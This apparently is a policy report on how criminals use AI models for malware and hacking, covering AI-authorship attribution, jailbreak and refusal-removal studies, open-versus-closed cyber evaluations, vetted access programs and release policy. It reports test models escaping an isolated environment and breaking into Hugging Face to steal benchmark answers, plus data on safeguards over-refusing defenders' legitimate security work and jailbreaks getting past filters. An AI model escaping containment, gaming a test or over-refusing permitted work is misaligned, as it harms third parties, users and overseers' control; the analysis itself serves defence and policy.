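Google Threat Intelligence Group found similar signs in two programs that hackers linked to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. One, CANFAIL, contained comments describing certain blocks of code as doing nothing, probably because the hackers had asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious parts. The other, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no useful reason.

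The criminals' exploit that Google found in May 2026 was more serious. It let an attacker who already had a user's password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing computers. Textbook formatting, tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score helped convince Google that AI had been involved. The flaw was also of a kind that language models are good at finding. The developers had made a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and automated scanners often miss such mistakes because the code runs normally.

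The exploit's style is better evidence that AI wrote it than that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google did not say why it thinks the model was not Gemini, though it can search its own records, and it did not name another model.

Style rarely identifies a model because most models were trained on similar public code and write similarly tidy code. Lin and colleagues could match criminal chatbots to models in 2023, but they had only six candidates and could ask each chatbot as many questions as they liked. An analyst with one script has many more candidates and cannot ask for another sample. The attacker may also have edited the code or had a second model rewrite it. Compiling usually removes comments and many names, and IBM X-Force warns that AI authorship is much harder to spot in compiled malware.

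Telling a mainstream model from its stripped version is even harder. Removing a model's refusals is not meant to change how it writes code, so the two may produce almost identical programs. Slopoly's variable names showed that the model had been writing openly malicious code, so IBM concluded that the attackers had got past any safeguards. They could have done so with a jailbreak or by using a stripped model.

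IBM also thought that Slopoly's quality suggested that a less advanced model wrote it. This is weak evidence, because an advanced model can write poor code in response to a vague request. IBM expects most attackers to rely on free, anonymous services or on models they run themselves, but Slopoly does little to support this forecast.

Attackers sometimes accidentally reveal which AI tool they used. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a set of fake cryptocurrency login pages, COINBAIT, that still loaded images from Lovable, a commercial service that builds websites with AI. The image links identified the service much more reliably than the style of the code could have, but they did not identify the underlying model, which such a service may get from another company.

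### The 3AM ransomware attack

Investigators can also look for signs of AI in an attacker's behaviour. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) describes an attack on a group of UK schools by a criminal using the 3AM ransomware, which lasted from 10 to 19 September 2026. The criminal stole 40 financial files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them.

In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November, Baciu distinguishes between attacks in which AI writes the malware, helps human programmers, or runs the break-in. AI seemed to partly run the 3AM break-in, with a person choosing the goals and a model doing much of the repetitive work. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker relied mainly on software already on the schools' computers, so the case provides more evidence about AI running attacks than about AI writing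 malware.

The main evidence that the attacker used a language model was the timing of the commands. When one failed, the attacker sent it again unchanged after 41 seconds, made a small correction 49 seconds later, and rewrote the whole command 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction. Across nine retries, the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however much the attacker changed, whereas moving to a new task took minutes. The attacker also contacted the schools' backup software in a way that did not match its manual, a typical mistake for a model relying on its training data.

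Sysdig had used similar reasoning about JADEPUFFER. According to Outpost24's *JADEPUFFER*, Sysdig cited code that contained its own explanations and a correction made 31 seconds after a failure, and concluded that a language model had run the whole operation once it was under way. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* cautions that the attack still needed a human.

The timing suggests AI use but does not prove it, because a skilled person with several versions of a command ready could send them just as quickly. That would not explain the mistake with the backup software, however. Baciu describes the case for AI as an interpretation of the attacker's behaviour and acknowledges its limits. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it could not tell which model the attacker had used or whether it ran locally. It also could not rule out a person copying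 text between a chatbot and the schools' network.

The command times could still help identify the model. If the attacker used a closed model, its maker could look for requests made within a few seconds of the commands.

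## Tests of what altered open-weight models can do

Logs and malware samples show what attackers have done with AI, but they rarely allow a fair comparison between models. In a controlled test, researchers can give the same task to a model before and after someone alters it, or to an open-weight model and a closed one. They can also measure separately whether a model complies with a request and how good its work is when it does, a distinction that the word "malicious" obscures.

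In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 requests for malicious code and put them to 29 models, first plainly and then disguised with 11 kinds of jailbreak. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the jailbroken ones. The second figure is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives an average of about 50%, and the three language models that graded the jailbroken answers classified between 41% and 63% of them as refusals.

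The graders also scored the quality of each answer, from 1 for irrelevant text to 4 for a detailed answer with well-developed code. OpenAI's o1 refused 77% of the jailbroken requests, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 34%. When they answered, the two were about equally good, with average scores that work out to roughly 3.6 and 3.7. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, averaged about 1.3 when it answered, so a criminal would get little from it even if it never refused.

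All 29 models date from early 2025 or before, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. The graders did not run the code, so the scores are only opinions about text.

### Compliance without ability

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, removed the refusals from three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. They wanted examples of insecure code to train software that detects it, so they asked each model to add a common database flaw to 70 safe programs. They ran every test three times, checked the results with three automatic scanners, and then examined anything the scanners flagged.

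| Parameters | Programs | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | Shorter | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | Shorter | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion | Shorter | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Before the models' refusals were removed, the largest model looked the least capable because it refused everything. The smallest had refused almost nothing, so the change made no real difference to it. It still failed more than half the time, often by copying out the safe program with an added comment or by editing the wrong part.

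Before the change, the 7-billion-parameter model refused most requests involving longer programs but succeeded in about 81% of the cases where it did answer. Its success rate once it stopped refusing was similar, at 90%, which suggests that the change made an existing ability available and added little or nothing to it.

This is the clearest available comparison of compliance and capability, but it covers only one family of models and one well-documented flaw. Adding a flaw to a program is much easier than writing malware that works on a stranger's computer. The two larger models might have differed more on a harder task.

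### What removing refusals costs

Changing a model's weights to stop it refusing could damage its other abilities. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared 42 altered models with their originals on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Some models lost more on a single test, and one model's programming score fell by 13.2 points. Young also found that newer models did not consistently retain their refusals better than older ones.

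Altered models seem to retain general knowledge especially well. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found changes of at most 2.1 points across six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found larger losses when it tested four models on very hard problems in mathematics, science and logic. Removing refusals typically lowered their scores by 5% to 30% of the original value. Breaking into a network takes many steps of reasoning, so it is probably more like these problems than a general-knowledge quiz. If so, an attacker would lose more capability than the small losses on easier tests suggest.

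Ability scores can also miss changes in a model's judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), altered models and the originals bet on financial markets using the same evidence. The altered models bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often, but predicted the market no better. An over-optimistic model might mislead a criminal who relies on it to judge whether an attack will work, though the study did not test this.

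Jailbreaking can reduce a model's performance more than changing its weights does. Young cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%. A jailbroken closed model may therefore give a criminal less of an advantage over a stripped open-weight model than its reputation suggests.

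### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

An attacker with a model's weights can do more than remove its refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

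The researchers fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, one to be as capable as possible in biology, and one to be as capable as possible at hacking. The first complied with nearly all unsafe requests, and removing its refusals did not reduce its general ability.

The researchers tested hacking ability in two ways. The first used "capture the flag" challenges, competition exercises where the player must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or solving a similar security puzzle. The second used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attacker must complete a series of steps. The researchers rated four of the ranges as easy and one as medium, and expected that a security professional could complete them all.

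Training for hacking made little difference. The specialised version did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company considered well below its threshold for high cyber risk. Every model scored 0% on the ranges unless the researchers gave it hints.

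Removing refusals didn't help either, because the original gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble using software tools, and giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so further training on hacking exercises did little to correct these weaknesses.

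An attacker could also make up for a weak model by trying repeatedly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. This might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, but only in biology, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model by a small margin. For hacking, they compared it only with o3, so the study does not show whether gpt-oss gave attackers anything they could not already get from another open-weight model.

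The study probably underestimated what a specialist could achieve. The training exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers gave the model fairly basic tools. Some margins of error were several percentage points wide. OpenAI also had a reason to want a reassuring answer, since the findings contributed to its decision to release the model. But the company used its most effective training methods, and few criminals could have made a more serious attempt.

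The result is much less reassuring now because it depended on the weaknesses of a 2025 model. Developers have since released the weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, some of which can complete simulated attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless by comparison while the total risk becomes severe.

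### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

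AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technical people with little security experience to ones for experts with at least ten years of it. It also tested them on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack on this network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Time between releases |
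|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

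The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These were the developers' standard releases, with their trained refusals intact. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but not consistently enough to affect the results. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks. An attacker who wants help breaking into a network may therefore not need a stripped version, although one who openly asks for ransomware still might.

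#### Why a gap of a few months can be large

The gap is a length of time, so when closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. Some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, when it tested the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much difference those jumps made. AISI tested it in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

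The two institutes also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, for about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results so easily. Moonshot left its safeguards on, but they did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the model's weights.

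Other estimates of the gap are similar but measure different things. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind in overall capability.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

By the end of 2026, open-weight models had matched closed models from that summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared a Moonshot model whose weights came out in November with an Anthropic model from June. The two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", while the capability available to anyone who could download a model had risen.

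AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The difference could easily be chance. AISI's new ranges include real-time antivirus software and machines with up-to-date security fixes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got past such defences in some attempts. It refused no tasks and needed no jailbreak.

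Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed attempt. The best closed models therefore still have a clear lead. But many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, so an attacker who targets them may not need the best model.

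### A large general model or a small specialist

A strong general coding model without refusals may well write better malware than a small model trained on malware. Most of the work in writing a malicious program is ordinary programming, which a large model has already learned from training on all kinds of software. Training a weak model on stolen or leaked malware may teach it what malicious code looks like without making it much better at debugging.

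The tests give this argument some support. In Carleo and colleagues' experiment, model size mattered a great deal even after all three models had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues found that general weaknesses, rather than a lack of security knowledge, limited gpt-oss. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly attributes the remaining gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones mainly to how reliably and efficiently a model can carry on a long operation and recover from setbacks.

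None of these studies directly compared a large general model with a small one trained on malware. The OpenAI study came closest, but it compared gpt-oss with a specialised version of itself. The extra training produced only a small gain, but a much weaker model may gain more because it has more to learn. GPT-J, the small model reportedly behind the original WormGPT, is so old that outperforming it would prove little.

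A fair comparison would test the small malware-trained model, the safeguard-stripped model it was built from, and a large general model that doesn't refuse requests, to show whether malware training helps more than size. Researchers would also have to run the code on isolated computers, because the malware-trained model might be better at writing convincing scripts that don't work.

A small specialized model could still outperform a general one on a narrow task. Someone with good records of which programs a particular antivirus product catches might train a model to disguise files so that the product misses them. A general model may have little information about that product. Small models are also cheap to run privately, and a criminal might accept worse code in return for secrecy.

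### Defences, attackers and alternatives

The hardest of these tests measure how well a model can break into computers, not how well it writes malware. The two abilities overlap, but someone can write an infostealer that spreads through fake downloads without having to navigate a company network. Good scores on cyber ranges are therefore strong evidence of general hacking ability and weaker evidence that a model can produce reliable malware. Li and colleagues did ask for malware, but they assessed it by judging text.

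The Last Ones also leaves out much of what protects a real company. It has no security staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. It gives the attacker a way into the network at the start and includes a planted route to the end. The newer ranges are more realistic, and Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes its results more worrying.

The usefulness of a success rate depends on the attacker. Kimi K3's one success in ten on The Last Ones would be little use to a spy who has a single target and cannot risk discovery. A ransomware gang that attacks hundreds of poorly defended companies can tolerate many failures, especially if each attempt costs a few dollars.

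The results also don't account for the attacker's skill. AISI's evaluators set up the models but gave them no help during the attack, so the scores could underestimate what an expert can do with a model and overestimate what a beginner can do.

The tests show how capable the models are, but they do not measure uplift, which is how much a model helps criminals beyond the alternatives they already have. Measuring the uplift from a stripped model would require giving similar people the same task with different help: the stripped model, the original model, a closed model, or only a search engine and existing software. The published comparisons between models do not include such an experiment.

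## Models whose makers lower the safeguards on purpose

AI companies also run versions of their own models that refuse less often than the public versions. They need these for testing because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it, as happened in Carleo and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI (2026) therefore measures hacking ability without the filters that normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* similarly reports Claude Opus 5.5's hacking scores "without safeguards", so ordinary Opus customers should not expect the same results.

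Companies also supply such versions to defenders, whose work can look like an attack. Someone investigating a break-in may need to ask a model what the attacker's commands did. A penetration tester may need a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, and that defenders need the blocked abilities too.

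### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out together in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to the public. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

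*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's filters block penetration testing and exploit writing. In most of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the blocked requests instead. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked should be harmless ones that Fable 5.1 blocked by mistake. This cannot be confirmed from the number of blocks, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

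Pogorelec notes that Claude Enterprise customers can, without applying, use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This access covers only that defensive work.

Because the two models share weights, Fable's extra protection depends largely on Anthropic running it. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters, just as anyone can with an open-weight model.

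### Anthropic's verification scheme

Most people who want to use Mythos for security work have to join the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, each of which includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
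| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The highest tier also includes the members of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which first gave Mythos to a small group of organisations in April.

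Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Those that want Red Team Access must also prove that they do this kind of work, for example with professional certifications, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic relies partly on their word, because they only have to attest that they check their staff's backgrounds and control the devices staff use.

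Even for approved participants, all tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. By default, Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic's most capable models automatically block some activities, including ransomware development, while the programme covers riskier work that both attackers and defenders do.

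Several of the rules would also hinder the criminal trade in stolen and resold access. Members of the lowest tier must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, they can no longer use long-lived keys. A member who wants to serve customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, since these would in effect be wrappers around an approved account.

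It is too early to tell how well this keeps criminals out. Anthropic found no cyber misuse on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026, but the programme expanded after that.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its own scheme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and divided it into two tiers in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders for jobs such as malware analysis, incident response and checking software fixes. This tier gives them general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

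Accounts of what this tier still blocks are hard to reconcile. OpenAI describes safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", but The Hacker News (2026) also quotes the company saying that Daybreak Blue "removes those guardrails". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI has probably removed the ordinary filters and kept narrower limits, including whatever refusals it trained into the model.

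Daybreak Red, the higher tier, offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity, so they differ from the public versions in skill as well as in safeguards. The first was GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The sellers of WormGPT and its successors claimed to offer such a model, and OpenAI seems to have actually made one, though only for customers it selects.

OpenAI is even more careful with GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get access at first, because of concern that malicious users could use it to make attacks much more powerful. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation needs further approval on top of Daybreak Red, and its staff must log in with more than a password. The model solved 48.5% of ExploitGym,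 a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Individuals can have Daybreak accounts too, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reported that from September they would need a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI also lets approved partners build its models into security products and managed services, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This extends the benefits to companies that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then depends on its partners to notice misuse by their customers.

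### The break-in at Hugging Face

A version that a company keeps for testing can do damage even without outside users. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced the models' refusals and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

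Nobody had asked the OpenAI models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, and has since deactivated it. A reduced-safeguard version can therefore do harm without a malicious user or a public release. The harm to Hugging Face seems to have been limited. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that the platform found no evidence of tampering with the AI tools it hosts. But OpenAI found that its models had also got into four accounts on other services.

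OpenAI was best placed to watch these models, and its security team noticed the unusual activity. But Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and begun to contain it by the time OpenAI contacted it.

It is less clear whether ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues that without guardrails there was nothing to stop the models. Filters that look for high-risk activity might well have interrupted them. Trained refusals may have mattered less, because they mostly guard against harmful requests and OpenAI's staff had a legitimate reason to ask for hacking. The models went wrong by going far beyond the task. OpenAI seems to have taken this problem seriously, since its *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the company trained its newer model to stay within the scope researchers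 set.

### Refusals during the investigation

Hugging Face began investigating before it knew whose models were responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code. The providers' filters blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers instead.

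Willison guesses that the commercial models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's filters may have hindered the victim of an attack by OpenAI's own models. Hugging Face apparently did not need a safeguard-stripped model either, which fits SaferAI's results for the standard GLM-5.2.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses the incident to argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. When a filter misclassifies a defender's request as an attack, an analyst has to do the work by hand, often while the real attacker is still in the network. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Talos thinks this was an acceptable tradeoff when closed models were far ahead of open-weight ones. Since then, open-weight models have mostly caught up in reasoning, and the newest closed models have even tighter guardrails.

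Other evidence suggests that Hugging Face's experience was not unusual. Axios reported in August that leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Scale Labs studied refusals of legitimate security work and found that safeguards still react mainly to dangerous-sounding words. This is a particular problem for defenders, who need those words to describe an attack.

Talos's claim that attackers pay "none of this penalty" is too strong. Refusals delayed some of the attackers in its own study of logs, although a false claim of permission was usually enough to get past them. Hugging Face's staff, who had permission to investigate their own systems, got less help than many of those attackers.

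In a later newsletter, Cisco Talos argued that each organisation should set its own limits on its AI agents and be able to lift some temporarily for an authorised investigation. This makes sense for a well-run security team, but an AI company cannot offer every customer the same freedom, because a criminal could also claim to run a security team. Startups that rent out models stripped of safeguards without strong identity checks have largely accepted that risk.

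### Whether verified access is enough

OpenAI answers the defenders' complaint by saying they should apply for access in advance. After the break-in, it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and encouraged other defenders to join. Anthropic's lowest tier explicitly permits incident response and malware analysis, so a member would probably have got the help Hugging Face needed. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked by mistake.

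The main weakness is slow approval. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models attacked Hugging Face over a single weekend and carried out tens of thousands of actions. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so a company that applied after discovering such an attack might not hear back until the attack was over. An administrator at a large company would then have to switch the access on. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

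The alternatives also take preparation. Talos says that buying the specialised chips to run a large model can take months, and that few security teams have the staff to run one. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. As a cheaper option, Talos suggests that companies use a closed model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model they control, which may be less capable but will be available during an attack.

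Cost is a weaker objection, at least for basic access. Anthropic accepts applications from customers on its ordinary paid plans, and Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token (the unit of text companies charge by) as Fable. GPT-6 Cyber costs two and a half times as much, by TrustList's figures. For many small organisations, either would still be cheaper than buying hardware. The higher tiers bring other expenses, such as background checks and company-controlled devices. A large bank probably has these already, but a two-person testing firm may not.

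O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, worries most about the people who maintain open-source software. Large companies depend on their code, but the maintainers have no corporate security budgets and must deal with the flaws that other people's AI tools find. This criticism applies more to GPT-6 Cyber than to Anthropic's programme, which lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access. Anthropic (2026) also offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A free scan can still add to a volunteer's work, because someone has to check and fix each reported flaw.

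Independent researchers who write exploits have a stronger complaint, because Anthropic does not let individuals apply for the tier that covers this work, however good their record. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These rules make it harder for criminals to gain access through a front company, but they also exclude some skilled people who find flaws before criminals do. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes the vetted programmes as part of the problem.

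Other defenders may qualify but be unable to accept the terms. Evidence from a break-in often contains customers' personal data, and some organisations cannot let an AI company keep it. Anthropic makes exceptions for certain customers and is developing a system that would let customers store the data themselves. Anthropic also reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government, which might deter a foreign power company that doesn't want American officials to know which of its systems it is testing.

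Verification also cannot guarantee that a model will stay available. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, partly because of a report that users could bypass their guardrails, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's customers temporarily lost access to Fable 5. A defender running an open-weight model on its own server would have kept access to it.

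## What the evidence implies for releasing a model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can notice misuse and respond to it, and publishing the weights gives up that ability permanently. Keeping them private does not prevent misuse, however, since criminals have written malware with mainstream closed models.

### Four ways to release a model

The main choices differ mostly in what the developer can still do after something goes wrong.

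| Choice | Safeguards that survive | Who can detect misuse | Can the developer reverse it? | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General closed release | All of them | The developer | Yes | Ordinary customers, and defenders as far as the filters allow |
| Closed release with stronger access for verified users | All of them for the public; identity checks, monitoring and narrower filters for verified users | The developer | Yes, even for one customer at a time | Defenders who qualify |
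| Delayed release of weights | All of them until publication, then the same as for immediate release | The developer until publication, then only hosts | Only until publication | Approved partners first, then everyone |
| Immediate release of weights | Trained refusals until someone removes them, and gaps in what the model learned | Hosts; nobody on a private computer | No | Anyone who needs a private copy, including criminals |

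A developer can start with closed access and publish the weights later, but cannot take the weights back once they are published. This favours starting with closed access when the evidence about a model is unclear. The drawback is that people who need a private copy have to wait.

Delaying a model's release protects the public only while the delay lasts, so its value depends on what people do with the time. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese lab had publicly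 given safety as a reason for such a delay.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals come with the published weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published these results through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Stronger refusals might not have helped for long, since a version with the refusals removed was circulating by early October.

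Developers who delay releasing a model's weights can widen access in stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that had just released two open-weight models, suggests starting with a limited group of users, then offering monitored access to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Another intermediate step is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that this preserves most of the benefits of openness, but it does not help customers who cannot send their data to an outside company.

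*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes making the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. The think tank CFG suggests that in future only verified users might be able to download the weights of some advanced models. This would be a much weaker safeguard than verified access to a closed model, because a single recipient could leak the weights to everyone.

### Marginal risk and the right comparison

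The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If *A* is everything already available, *m* is the new model and *H* is the expected harm, then:

marginal risk = *H*(*A* and *m*) − *H*(*A*)

The answer depends heavily on what counts as already available. Criminals can download models that no longer refuse, so *A* has to include the best of these models.

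Suppose a developer has 100 test tasks that represent steps in making and using malware. The best existing open-weight model completes 15 of them with its refusals intact and 60 after they are removed. The new model completes 10 with its refusals intact and 65 after they are removed.

| Comparison | New model | Existing model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with refusals | 10 | 15 | −5 |
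| New model stripped, existing model with refusals | 65 | 15 | +50 |
| Both stripped | 65 | 60 | +5 |

Only the third comparison shows what publishing the weights would add. The first makes publication look harmless, and would do so even if the stripped new model could complete all 100 tasks. The second treats abilities that anyone could already download as risks added by the new model.

Before releasing a closed model, the developer should test it as customers will receive it, including with plausible jailbreaks, and compare it with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards. A filter that blocks only tasks the stripped model does equally well may inconvenience defenders more than it hinders determined criminals.

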